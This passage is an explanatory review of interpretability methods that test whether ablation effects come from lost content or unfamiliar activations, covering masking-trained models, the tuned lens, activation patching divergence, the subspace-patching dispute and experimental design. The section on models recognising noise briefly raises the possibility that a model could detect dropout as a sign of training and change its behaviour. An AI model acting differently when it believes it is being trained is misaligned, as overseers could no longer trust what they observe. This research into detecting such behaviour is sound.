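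### Checking that the blanks have become familiar

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this training to any amount of masking. They left half the texts in each training batch intact and masked the rest, each at a random rate between 0% and 100%. With the language model RoBERTa, they found no loss of performance on intact texts across 16 datasets. Training took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial datasets.

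They checked the result with completely masked texts. Such a text reveals only its length, so a sensible model should do at least as well as one that always chooses the most frequent category. Models trained normally did worse. A lack of information alone can't explain this, because a model can choose the most frequent category without any information from the text. Models trained with masking reached the expected level. This check doesn't require knowing which words matter, because all of them are masked.

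The expected score is unknown for partly masked texts, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test. They recorded the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then tested whether the activations on other masked texts came from the same distribution. They ran this test separately for each importance method, because masking the words a method selects differs from masking words at random. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. Passing means that the test found no difference, which does not prove that the inputs are in-distribution. The test can also raise false alarms, as it did on one dataset when it flagged completely masked texts that the model handled well, probably because the validation texts included few examples with nearly everything masked.

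Zheng and colleagues also limit how much of an input the test can remove. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of their elements missing at random, and use $\beta$ as the limit in the test. If an input has 1,000 elements and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit is 100 elements. Removing half of a 400-element explanation would exceed this, so the method removes a random quarter of it instead.

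Zheng and colleagues tested their measure by making an importance method worse in steps, so that they knew the correct ranking of the versions in advance. Their measure recovered this ranking better than earlier ones did, across images, text and time series. The standard measure, which lacks the additional training and the limit, sometimes rated random explanations above correct ones. However, the limit controls only the number of missing elements, and the bird photographs show that their arrangement can matter as much. A compact gap could still be unfamiliar to a model trained on scattered ones.

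A more recent approach trains a model to handle blanks as part of its normal operation. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes a network that selects a few parts of each input and learns to give the same prediction from these parts as from the whole input. The rest can be filled with fixed values, random values that fit the selected parts, or values chosen to change the prediction if possible. A prediction that stays the same with fixed values may depend on those particular values, whereas one that stays the same with values chosen to change it holds for a whole range of inputs, to the extent that the search for such values was thorough.

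All of these methods change the model and, like dropout, may lead it to rely on more of its input. This isn't a problem if the developers deploy the model trained with masking, because they are then testing the model in use. Madsen and colleagues present this as an advantage over ROAR. But a more robust copy gives only indirect evidence about why an existing model's performance collapsed when it was given zeros.

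### Translating for a frozen model

To test whether information is absent or just in an unreadable form, an experimenter can leave the model unchanged and train only a translator, a small function that converts one part's output into a form another part can read. For example, suppose a later component reads only the second entry of a vector, but the information is in the first. Whether the vector is (3, 0) or (7, 0), the component receives 0 and fails. A translator that swaps the entries fixes this completely. If the vector were (0, 0) for every input, no translator could help, because the vector would contain no information about the input.

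The same ambiguity arises when researchers try to read a language model's developing prediction from its middle layers. The logit lens takes the hidden state $h_i$ after some layer $i$ and applies the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into a score for each word. Li and Janson note that this is equivalent to zero ablation of all later layers, since setting their updates to zero leaves $h_i$ in place of the final hidden state $h_N$. If the prediction makes no sense, the model may not have computed the next word yet, or it may represent the word in a form that the final step cannot read.

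The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed in 2023, adds a trained translator for each layer. The translator is an affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$\hat h_N=W_i h_i+b_i.$$

The model stays frozen while training adjusts $W_i$ and $b_i$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting prediction and the model's final prediction. The lens can therefore recover predictions that the logit lens misses because earlier layers represent them differently.

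The map's constant $b_i$ can supply the average of the missing updates, much as mean ablation does, while its matrix $W_i$ can rearrange and rescale the information. An experimenter could separate these effects by training $b_i$ alone first. Any improvement would come from restoring a constant. If adding $W_i$ improved the results further, that would suggest the information was in a different form.

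The tuned lens can fail even when the information is present, because an affine map can read only some forms. Li and Janson demonstrated this with a translator that uses the model's own later MLPs. At the position that predicts the next word, they replaced the output of every later attention layer with a fitted constant. This stopped further information from arriving from other positions, but the MLPs could still process what was already there.

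In GPT-2-XL, this translator's divergence from the model's prediction fell below 0.01 at about layer 35 of 48, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. The hidden state at layer 35 thus already contained nearly everything needed for the prediction, partly in a form that an affine map could not convert. The better translator also had far fewer trainable parameters. Its constants for all 48 layers would total 76,800 numbers, while a single tuned-lens matrix contains 2.56 million because GPT-2-XL's hidden states have 1,600 entries.

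### Stitching networks and retraining the last layer

Model stitching applies the same idea to two separate networks. An experimenter takes the early layers of one trained network and the late layers of another, freezes both, and trains a small layer to connect them. Bansal and colleagues used it in 2021 to compare what different networks represent. Two networks trained from different random weights may represent the same features in different entries of their activation vectors, so connecting them directly can fail even though each works well alone. If a simple connecting layer restores performance, the first network's activations contain what the second needs, and the direct connection failed because of the form of those activations.

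Cai and colleagues use a related control for images with missing pixels. They freeze all the hidden layers of the classifier and retrain only the last layer, which converts the extracted features into categories. If accuracy recovers, the frozen layers still extracted useful features from the altered images, but the original last layer did not map them to the right categories. If accuracy does not recover, the features may be gone, or the blanks may have disrupted the frozen layers before they could extract anything, which retraining the last layer cannot repair.

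This control also takes much less computation than ROAR. Cai and colleagues estimate that it is 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses 10% of the training images and 10% of the usual number of passes through them. It also stays closer to the original model, because a new last layer can only use features that the original hidden layers produce.

### When the translator works out the answer

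A translator with enough capacity can solve the task instead of translating. If a hidden state contains the numbers 17 and 25 separately, the translator could learn to add them and output 42. Its success would show that the two numbers were present, but not that the model had already calculated their sum.

Limiting the translator's capacity reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An affine map can add two numbers if the hidden state represents each by its size along some direction. But suppose the state contains two independent values, each either −1 or +1, and the answer is their product. No weighted sum of the two values predicts the product better than chance, while a small network with one hidden layer can calculate it exactly. An experimenter can therefore try a constant, then an affine map, then a small network, and report the score at each step. Recovery with a very simple translator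 is the strongest evidence that the content was already in a nearly readable form.

To measure how well the translator can score without any content, the experimenter shuffles the inputs and trains an identical translator on hidden states from the wrong ones. This second translator can learn only general facts, such as which answers are common. If it scores 30% and the translator with the correct states scores 75%, general facts cannot explain the 45-point difference. The experimenter can also train a translator on the raw input embeddings. If it scores as well as the one trained on the correct hidden states, the frozen layers may have contributed nothing that the translator could not compute from the embeddings.

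Testing on held-out data guards against memorization. A translator with 2.56 million parameters could memorize a few thousand training examples, but that would not help it with new ones. However, held-out data cannot show whether the translator has learned to do the task itself, because a translator that has learned to add will also add numbers that were not in its training data. The experimenter therefore also needs to limit the translator's capacity.

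A translator can also exploit coincidences. If an early hidden state indicates only that a sentence is about France, a translator could learn to predict "Paris" from it before the model has retrieved the city's name. Li and Janson test for such shortcuts with a procedure from Belrose and colleagues. They change the hidden state along one direction and compare the effects on the translator's prediction and the model's own. One measure is whether the changes that affect the model most also affect the translator most, and another is whether the two predictions shift in the same way. If a change alters only the translator's prediction, the translator probably relies on something the model does not use. The translator built from the model's MLPs did better than the tuned lens on both measures at every layer of GPT-2-XL.

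Even a translator that passes all these checks shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. DLR hardly used the arithmetic steps in its latent tokens. Li and Janson found a similar gap when they gave GPT-2-XL text classification tasks with worked examples in the prompt. On one dataset of Wikipedia topics, reading the best middle layer with their translator gave answers 18.0 points more accurate than the model's own output, compared with 2.9 points for the tuned lens. When the worked examples were wrong, the advantages were 28.8 and 19.2 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best layer was chosen afterwards. One proposed explanation is that the model forms a correct answer early, and later layers change it to match the examples.

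## Can an ordinary-looking replacement still mislead?

A value taken from another input can be ordinary by itself and still mislead later layers, because it may never occur together with the rest of the network's current state.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a small example. A layer computes

$$y=h_1-h_2+\tfrac12 h_3+\tfrac12 h_4,$$

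and the network's decision depends on whether $y$ is positive. In real activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ affect the decision. One input produces (1, 1, 1, 1), for which $y=1$. Another produces (3, 3, −1, −1), for which $y=-1$. If an experimenter copies only $h_2$ from the second input into the first, the result is (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y=-1$. The decision switches to that of the second input, as if $h_2$ had carried it. The value 3 is ordinary for $h_2$, but it never occurs together with $h_1=1$. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in real models, except where a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

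### Leaving the circle

Grant and colleagues prove that copying single entries between activations can almost always create an unnatural one. Suppose that the activations for one category fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Two points on its edge are $c+(r,0)$ and $c+(0,r)$. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the second gives $c+(r,r)$, whose distance from the centre is

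$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=r\sqrt2\approx1.41\,r.$$

Each coordinate has a natural value, but the point lies outside the disc. If the activations filled the disc evenly, only between 9% and 10% of randomly chosen pairs would produce a point outside it.

The general version of the proof identifies the sets of activations that an experimenter can never leave by copying coordinates between activations. An experimenter can build any combination of individually possible values by starting from a natural activation and copying in coordinates from others, one at a time. A set that copying never leaves must therefore contain every such combination. Among convex sets, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes do.

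In a network, this would mean that each entry varies independently of the others. Li and Janson remark that the other neurons in a layer usually predict a neuron's value almost exactly, which suggests that real activations are far from independent. The argument also applies to exchanging whole attention heads instead of single entries. However, it shows only that some exchanges produce an unnatural state, not that this state affects the result.

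### Measurements on three methods

Grant and colleagues checked whether three common methods produce unnatural activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions, in order to move an activation from one condition to the other.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction puts the autoencoder's approximation of an activation in place of the original.
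- Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in activation space that correspond to one variable of a supposed algorithm, such as which of two names came first. The experimenter then replaces only the part of the activation along those directions with its value from another input.

Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this result does not make the methods invalid or the published conclusions based on them wrong.

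The earth mover's distance can also miss unnatural combinations. If an experimenter swapped complete hidden states among a fixed group of texts, the group would still contain the same hidden states, so the distance would be 0, even though each hidden state would now be combined with the keys and values of a different text.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an activation divergent if it falls outside the natural range, and harmless if the divergence doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two entries, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other has no effect. In general, adding $v$ to an activation $h$ has no effect on a layer with weight matrix $W$ when $Wv=0$, because $W(h+v)=Wh$. Or a later layer may use only the sign of an entry, in which case replacing 5 with 1 has no effect, even if 1 never occurs alongside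 the other values.

Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the experimenter's claim. Two changes that cancel in a sum do not affect a claim about the layer's output, but they could invalidate a claim about what each entry contributes to that output.

Pernicious divergence can open a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural activations in the same situation. Grant and colleagues construct a layer with three units that each output zero when their input is negative:

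$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1&=\max(0,\;0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\\
u_2&=\max(0,\;h_2-0.5),\\
u_3&=\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).
\end{aligned}
$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means category A. Each category has two natural activations. An experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the category averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
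|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

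In the first altered case, the network's output depends entirely on the third unit, which is never active for a natural A or B. In the second, the network uses the first unit, as it does for the first natural A. The network outputs A both times, so the experiment misleadingly seems to confirm that the difference between the averages captures how the network recognises A.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. The answer then no longer switches to A, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the switch. However, in both cases the nearest mixture is the average of the A activations, which the network scores 0. The correction therefore also removes the effect in the second case, where the hidden unit played no part. As with the component that is always −1 or +1, the network can handle an average of natural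 values badly.

Divergence can also cause a dormant behavioural change, which appears only in situations the experimenter did not test. Grant and colleagues add a third category, C, to the network, along with a context value that favours it. For the first altered activation, the network outputs A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. For the original B activation, it outputs C only when the context value exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would record a successful change from B to A and miss the new sensitivity to context.

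### The counterfactual latent loss

One remedy is to look for interventions that leave activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues do this for DAS with an additional training term, the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose that an intervention should produce a state in which one variable is "first" and another is "plural". The experimenter averages natural activations that have both properties and uses the average, $h_{\text{CL}}$, as a target for the altered activation $\hat h$:

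$$\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}=\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}}).$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity. Ordinary DAS training rewards only the predicted behaviour. The researchers add $\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}$ with an adjustable weight, so the search also favours directions that keep $\hat h$ near the target. The model's own weights stay fixed.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on the new loss term reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the success rate of the interventions. The researchers also tested a small artificial network with ten categories, two relevant features and 16 entries of pure noise. There they applied a version of the loss only to the relevant directions and did not reward correct behaviour. The distance along the two features was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the new loss, and the success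 rates were 99.7% and 99.9% respectively.

Directions found with the new loss also worked better on categories not included in the search. Across 30 training runs, the success rate on these new categories tended to be lower when the distance was larger, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in success rate. However, the runs used three different combinations of losses, so distance may not be the only cause.

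The loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay closed. They also have no general method for telling harmless divergence from pernicious divergence. The experimenter must know which variables to look for before choosing the natural activations for the target. Using an average as the target can also be a problem. In the network with three units, the average of the two A activations would be a target that the network does not classify as A.

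*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also notes that the loss does not specifically target pernicious divergence. To test methods that might detect this divergence, the researchers add artificial pathways to real models. The pathways have no effect on the study's normal prompts, so the researchers know that any intervention that works through them is misleading. They can then score each detection method against known cases.

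### The dispute over subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), published two years before the work by Grant and colleagues, showed how an intervention along a single direction can produce the expected behaviour by an unexpected route. In its simplest example, a network turns an input $x$ into three values, $(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value does not affect the output. The second could, but it is dormant because it is always 0, so only the third normally passes on the input.

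Suppose an experimenter changes the activation only along a direction that mixes the first two values equally. The original input is 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the replacement comes from an input of 5, with activation (5, 0, 5). The experimenter adds the same amount to the first two values until their sum rises from 1 to 5, matching the other input. Each value rises by 2, so the activation becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as if the experimenter had replaced the third value. The information about the other input came from the first value, but it affected the output through the dormant second value.

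Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Attention heads in the eighth and ninth of the model's twelve layers write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and the name movers read it later. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this signal in an MLP between those heads and the name movers, and another in the residual stream just after that MLP. They then inserted values from a prompt with the names in the opposite order.

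| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
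| The same direction without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The MLP has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the independent directions have no effect on its output. The removed part clearly separated the two name orders, so the MLP contained this information in a form that could not affect the output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test.

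Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion. They acknowledge that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, as in the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, but think this is unlikely. They found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the directions do not depend on what the MLP learned. Their reasoning also implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, and they find it implausible that all these MLPs take part in the task.

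Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject this description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations generally vary along some directions that the next weights map to zero, so a direction can be faithful to the network's computation and still have a component along them. They see the supposed illusions as facts about the geometry of activations.

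Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third value in the three-value network to show that it can reject a good direction. They remove the part of this value's direction that the output weights ignore and change the activation along what remains. The output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction keeps 20% of its effect. The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than the original. If it is rescaled to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires, the output is 5, which is the full effect. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' wider point even though the 20% figure does not hold under Makelov and colleagues' definition.

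Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Only 4.2% of answers switched, compared with the rates of around 85% they report for DAS in another study, and they read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the lead can shrink a lot when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the lead shrinks by about half. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together reverse the answer.

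The most useful evidence on whether the MLP normally carries the signal comes from replacing its whole activation, which does not rely on the disputed test. This replacement keeps the natural relationships among the MLP's internal values, and it slightly strengthened the correct answer. Wu and colleagues also find little sign of the signal in the MLP, with a success rate of 4% there and 70% in the residual stream. The two sides agree on where DAS works and disagree mainly about what an effect in the MLP means. Christopher Potts co-wrote both the reply and the 2025 paper by Grant and colleagues, which counts any change along a dormant direction as divergence.

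The dispute affects evidence from specific effects, such as the colour shift after swapping register tokens, or CALR's predicted wrong answers after swapping blocks of latents. A specific effect makes general disruption unlikely, but it could in principle come through a dormant pathway. This risk is lower in those two experiments because the researchers swapped whole vectors and did not search for a direction that produced the desired result. Chang and colleagues did search for such directions in latent tokens, so their result is more open to this objection.

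### Noise that a model can recognise

Random noise doesn't carry misleading information from another input, but a model may still respond to the noise itself. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues reported in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (April 2026) that language models can often identify where someone has disturbed their activations.

The researchers tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences and disturbed the activations of only one, at the outputs of the attention and MLP components in every layer. They used either dropout, which zeroes some entries and scales up the rest, or Gaussian noise, which adds random values with an average of 0. They asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models performed at chance or below with no disturbance, but all eight reached about 80% accuracy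 or more when the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

The models might have chosen the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check this, the researchers asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer at least 95% of these questions correctly. For Qwen3-32B, this range extended to a dropout rate of 54%. A model can therefore detect dropout that sets more than half of the entries in these outputs to zero and still understand a simple sentence.

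The models did not need a second sentence for comparison. When the researchers showed only one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it, each model answered yes at most 12.6% of the time when the sentence was undisturbed. At the top of the range, most models answered yes at least 66.0% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. The disturbances did not produce a similar rise in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

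Naming the type of disturbance was harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved steadily as both types became stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards the word "dropout" and correctly identified the strongest noise only 14.5% of the time, but this rose to 86.7% when the choices were "masking" and "jitter". None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. With labelled examples in the prompt, most of the other models could also distinguish the two types.

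It is unclear how the models do this. Most models assigned a higher probability to a disturbed second sentence than to the same sentence without the disturbance, so the disturbance did not simply make sentences less probable. Fornasiere and colleagues speculate that the models track how far activations lie from their expected range, but they did not test this.

The experiment shows that noise can give a model usable information about its own state, and later layers might respond to that information. Fornasiere and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could treat dropout as a sign that it is in training and change its behaviour, though they did not observe this. The experiment added noise to real activations, whereas matched noise replaces them, so it does not show that matched noise is a poor control. In the DINO vision transformers, matched noise in the registers did no measurable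 harm.

### Why distance cannot settle the matter

The effect of a replacement depends on what later layers compute as well as on its distance from natural activations, so a nearby replacement can do more damage than a distant one. Suppose two entries of a natural activation are always equal and lie between 0 and 100, and a later unit becomes active only if they differ by more than 0.5. Replacing (50, 50) with (500, 500) takes the activation far outside its natural range, but the unit stays inactive. Replacing it with (50, 51) activates the unit, although both values are ordinary and the nearest natural activation is only 0.7 away. If the unit used just the first entry, (50, 51) would be harmless.

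Researchers still use small distances to defend their results. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) changed activations in Gemma 3 to find out where the model forms the confidence it states in words. The altered activations had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. The same changes at the next token position moved the activations about as far but had a markedly different effect on stated confidence. The researchers conclude that general disruption did not cause their result.

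The comparison between positions is good evidence that not every change of this size would have had the same effect. But one position may still have been more sensitive to a small unnatural change, as the unit in the example is to (50, 51). Cosine similarity is also a weak test here, as it was for DINOv3's patch features, because even natural activations from different trials had similarities of about 0.997 to 1. A similarity of 0.991 would meet the researchers' limit of 0.99 but fall outside this natural range.

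Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account, so it would identify (50, 51) as unusual. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags an altered activation when this distance exceeds 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the intervention's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the scores, and harmless otherwise. This rule cannot distinguish a misleading effect from a real one, since replacing important content should also have a large effect. The limit of 2 is also too low for long vectors, unless the software first adjusts for the number of entries. If natural activations have 768 entries and follow the fitted bell curve exactly, their typical distance is about 28, so nearly all of them would exceed the limit.

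Grant and colleagues propose a more direct check of how later layers respond. The experimenter finds the natural activations nearest to the altered one, estimates the directions in which they vary, and isolates the part of the altered activation that lies outside those directions. The experimenter then adds this part to many other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. If it never does, the experimenter classifies the divergence as harmless. The check covers only the activations and contexts tried, so it can miss a dormant change that appears elsewhere.

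## How should a test be designed to separate the two causes?

Replacing an activation with zeros removes its content and often gives later layers an unfamiliar input. To separate these two causes, an experimenter has to change one without the other. This requires a two-by-two design in which the content is either kept or removed and its form is either familiar or unfamiliar.

| | Content kept | Content removed |
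|---|---|---|
| Familiar form | Intact activation | Value from another input |
| Unfamiliar form | Activation plus a fixed offset | Zeros |

"Familiar" describes the value by itself here, since a value from another input can still clash with the rest of the network's state.

Studies usually don't test the condition in the lower-left cell. Viveiros and colleagues, for example, never gave a latent reasoning model the right latents in an unfamiliar form.

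### Keeping the content in an unfamiliar form

The empty cell needs a change that makes an activation unusual without erasing anything. An invertible change does this, because it never turns two different activations into the same one. The simplest example is to add the same vector $c$ to the activation $h$ for every input:

$$f(h)=h+c,\qquad h=f(h)-c.$$

Adding a fixed vector $c$ to an activation $h$ preserves all its information about the input, because a later layer could in principle subtract $c$ to recover $h$. Reordering the entries in the same way for every input also preserves this information. Squaring the entries can lose information, because −1 and +1 both become 1. Zero ablation removes all the information in the activation, since it turns every activation into the same vector.

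The later layers have no step that subtracts $c$, so the score may fall even though all the information is still there. Any fall measures the effect of the unfamiliar form.

A useful offset for comparison with zeros is minus the component's mean activation. Adding it leaves only each activation's deviation from the mean, which holds the content and averages zero, so the altered activations are centred on the zero vector. In the earlier example with 9 and 11, the offset turns the values into −1 and +1. The gap is 1 for the mean, due to lost content, and 100 for this offset, due to unfamiliar form. Together they equal the gap of 101 for zeros.

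If the mean is already close to zero, this offset changes little, and the experimenter needs another invertible change, such as rearranging the entries. A very large offset can erase information through rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 10,000 are 64 apart, so adding 10,000 to either 9 or 11 gives 9,984, and the two can no longer be distinguished.

An offset can also point in a direction that later layers ignore. A preserved score then shows only that this offset was harmless. Testing several offsets of the same length in different directions reduces this risk. To check the software, the experimenter can subtract the offset before the next layer, which should restore the intact score.

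### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when intact, 85% with a component's values taken from other inputs, 55% with an offset, and 50% with zeros.

| | Content kept | Content removed | Cost of removing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar form | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Unfamiliar form | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Cost of unfamiliar form | 35 points | 35 points | |

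Removing the content lowers the score by 5 points in either form, and using the unfamiliar form lowers it by 35 points with or without the content. These two effects add up to the whole 40-point drop with zeros.

Now suppose that the score with zeros is 30% and the other three scores stay the same. The fall is 60 points, but the separate costs still add up to only 40. The remainder is the interaction, the extra cost of making both changes together:

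$$(90-30)-(90-85)-(90-55)=20.$$

This could happen if the model can normally recover the missing content from other tokens, but the unfamiliar vector disrupts that recovery.

There is no longer a unique way to divide the 60 points between content and form. Removing the content lowers the score by 5 points in the familiar form but by 25 in the unfamiliar one. Counting content first therefore attributes 5 points to content and 55 to form, while counting form first attributes 25 to content and 35 to form. Averaging the two orders gives 15 for content and 45 for form, but this is only a convention. Under the bound from optimal ablation, lost information explains at most 5 points, and the interaction counts as part of the spoofing effect.

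Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when two exposures each raise the risk of a disease. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains that using risk differences leads to an additive model and using ratios leads to a multiplicative one, and that neither model points to a particular biological mechanism. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory research, in which two conditions have additive effects on memory strength but appear to interact in the probability of recall.

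If each change in the invented example multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, the expected score with zeros is 43.5%. On this scale, a score of 50% implies an interaction, with less damage than expected, while 30% is still worse than expected. Reporting all four scores lets readers apply either scale.

Guessing can also hide an interaction between the two causes. If every question has two possible answers, a model that guesses scores 50%, so the score with zeros could hardly fall below that even if the two causes strongly reinforced each other. A continuous measure such as the loss doesn't have this limit.

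### Matching the strangeness

A test can also compare the suspected disturbance with another that is equally strange in a particular respect. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masks Can Be Distracting* with masked diffusion language models, which start with mask tokens in place of the missing words and replace them with words, not necessarily from left to right. A long answer requires many masks after the prompt.

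One experiment tested whether extra masks make a model worse at using its prompt. Each prompt contained 10 solved examples of the relevant task, such as choosing the adjective from three words, mixed with 40 examples of an unrelated task about numbers. The test question was followed by one mask for the answer and then a varying number of extra masks. The model filled all the masks in one step, and only the first counted towards accuracy. The useful examples always stayed in the prompt, so a fall in accuracy could not come from removed content.

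Researchers tested LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch to fill in masks. Extra masks lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points in its base version and 27 in its instruction-tuned version. Any long run of identical tokens might have had this effect, so the researchers replaced the extra masks with repeated dots. The dots lowered accuracy by up to 3 points in the base version and 10 in the instruction-tuned version, so repetition alone did not cause most of the drop.

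The result was different for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model built from the weights of an ordinary language model. Adding about 20 extra masks lowered accuracy by 6 points in the base version and 8 in the instruction-following version, but adding dots instead had a largely similar effect, so there is little reason to think that masks are a special problem for Dream.

Dots are repetitive like the masks, but they are common in ordinary text and don't mark positions that the model has to fill. Long blocks of masks after a long intact prompt were also rare in the base model's training, so distribution shift could explain its decline. However, Piskorz and colleagues note that the instruction-following version was trained on this arrangement and declined in much the same way.

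A training experiment also suggests that familiarity with extra masks isn't enough to stabilise accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA for about 1,200 steps on prompts with different numbers of extra masks. Accuracy became much more stable when they trained it to give the right answer and also penalised differences between its predictions for the same prompt with different numbers of masks. Training it only to give the right answer did not have a similar benefit.

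### The order of work

The design works best if the experimenter settles the claim and the comparisons before looking at the results.

1. State the claim, including the task, the component and the layer that supplies the result. The layer matters because zeroing DINOv3's registers improved classification from intermediate layers but greatly reduced it from the last ones, as Parodi and colleagues found.
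2. Choose at least one replacement for each cell, and apply all of them at the same positions and layers. Otherwise a difference between two replacements may reflect where the experimenter applied them.
3. Include a positive control, such as the hidden image regions for latent tokens, and an unrelated component. The unrelated component shows how much damage the same operation does elsewhere. It should resemble the tested component in size and in the attention it receives.
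4. Measure how much each replacement disturbs later activations. A preserved score is weak evidence if the replacement changed almost nothing there, as with DINOv3's registers. A large disturbance need not do much damage, however. When Piskorz and colleagues measured how sensitive the answer was to each token, the average for extra masks was 0.282 in Dream's base version and 0.234 in LLaDA's, although Dream lost much less accuracy.
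5. Vary the strength. An experimenter can add a quarter of the offset, then half, then all of it. The content is the same at every step, so any growing loss must come from the form. Several strengths also show whether the damage builds up gradually or starts suddenly.
6. Report every replacement, including those that contradict the claim. A claim that the model relies on the content should hold even against the least damaging replacement, as in the test that Viveiros and colleagues applied to latent tokens.

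The rule in the last step prevents an experimenter from claiming that the network relies on the content just because one replacement hurt performance. The rule does not establish that the content makes no difference, because a test can miss a real difference.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

A conventional significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. A p-value above 0.05 means they would not be very surprising. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that the effect may be absent, or the study may have been too small to detect it. By August 2016, 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

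Parodi and colleagues make a similar mistake. Zeroing the registers caused a drop of 36.6 points in the small DINOv3 and 36.5 in the larger one, and they take a p-value of 0.80 as confirmation that the two models depend on their registers equally. The confidence intervals for the drops are 34.8 to 38.3 and 34.6 to 38.2. If the two errors are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2.0 to 2.2 points. The drops are therefore probably within 3 points of each other, but the data do not show that they are within 1.

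An equivalence test checks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The experimenter first fixes a margin $m$, the smallest difference that would matter for the claim. One test then checks whether the difference is below $m$, and another whether it is above $-m$. If both succeed at the 5% level, the experimenter can conclude that the difference lies between $-m$ and $m$. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $m$.

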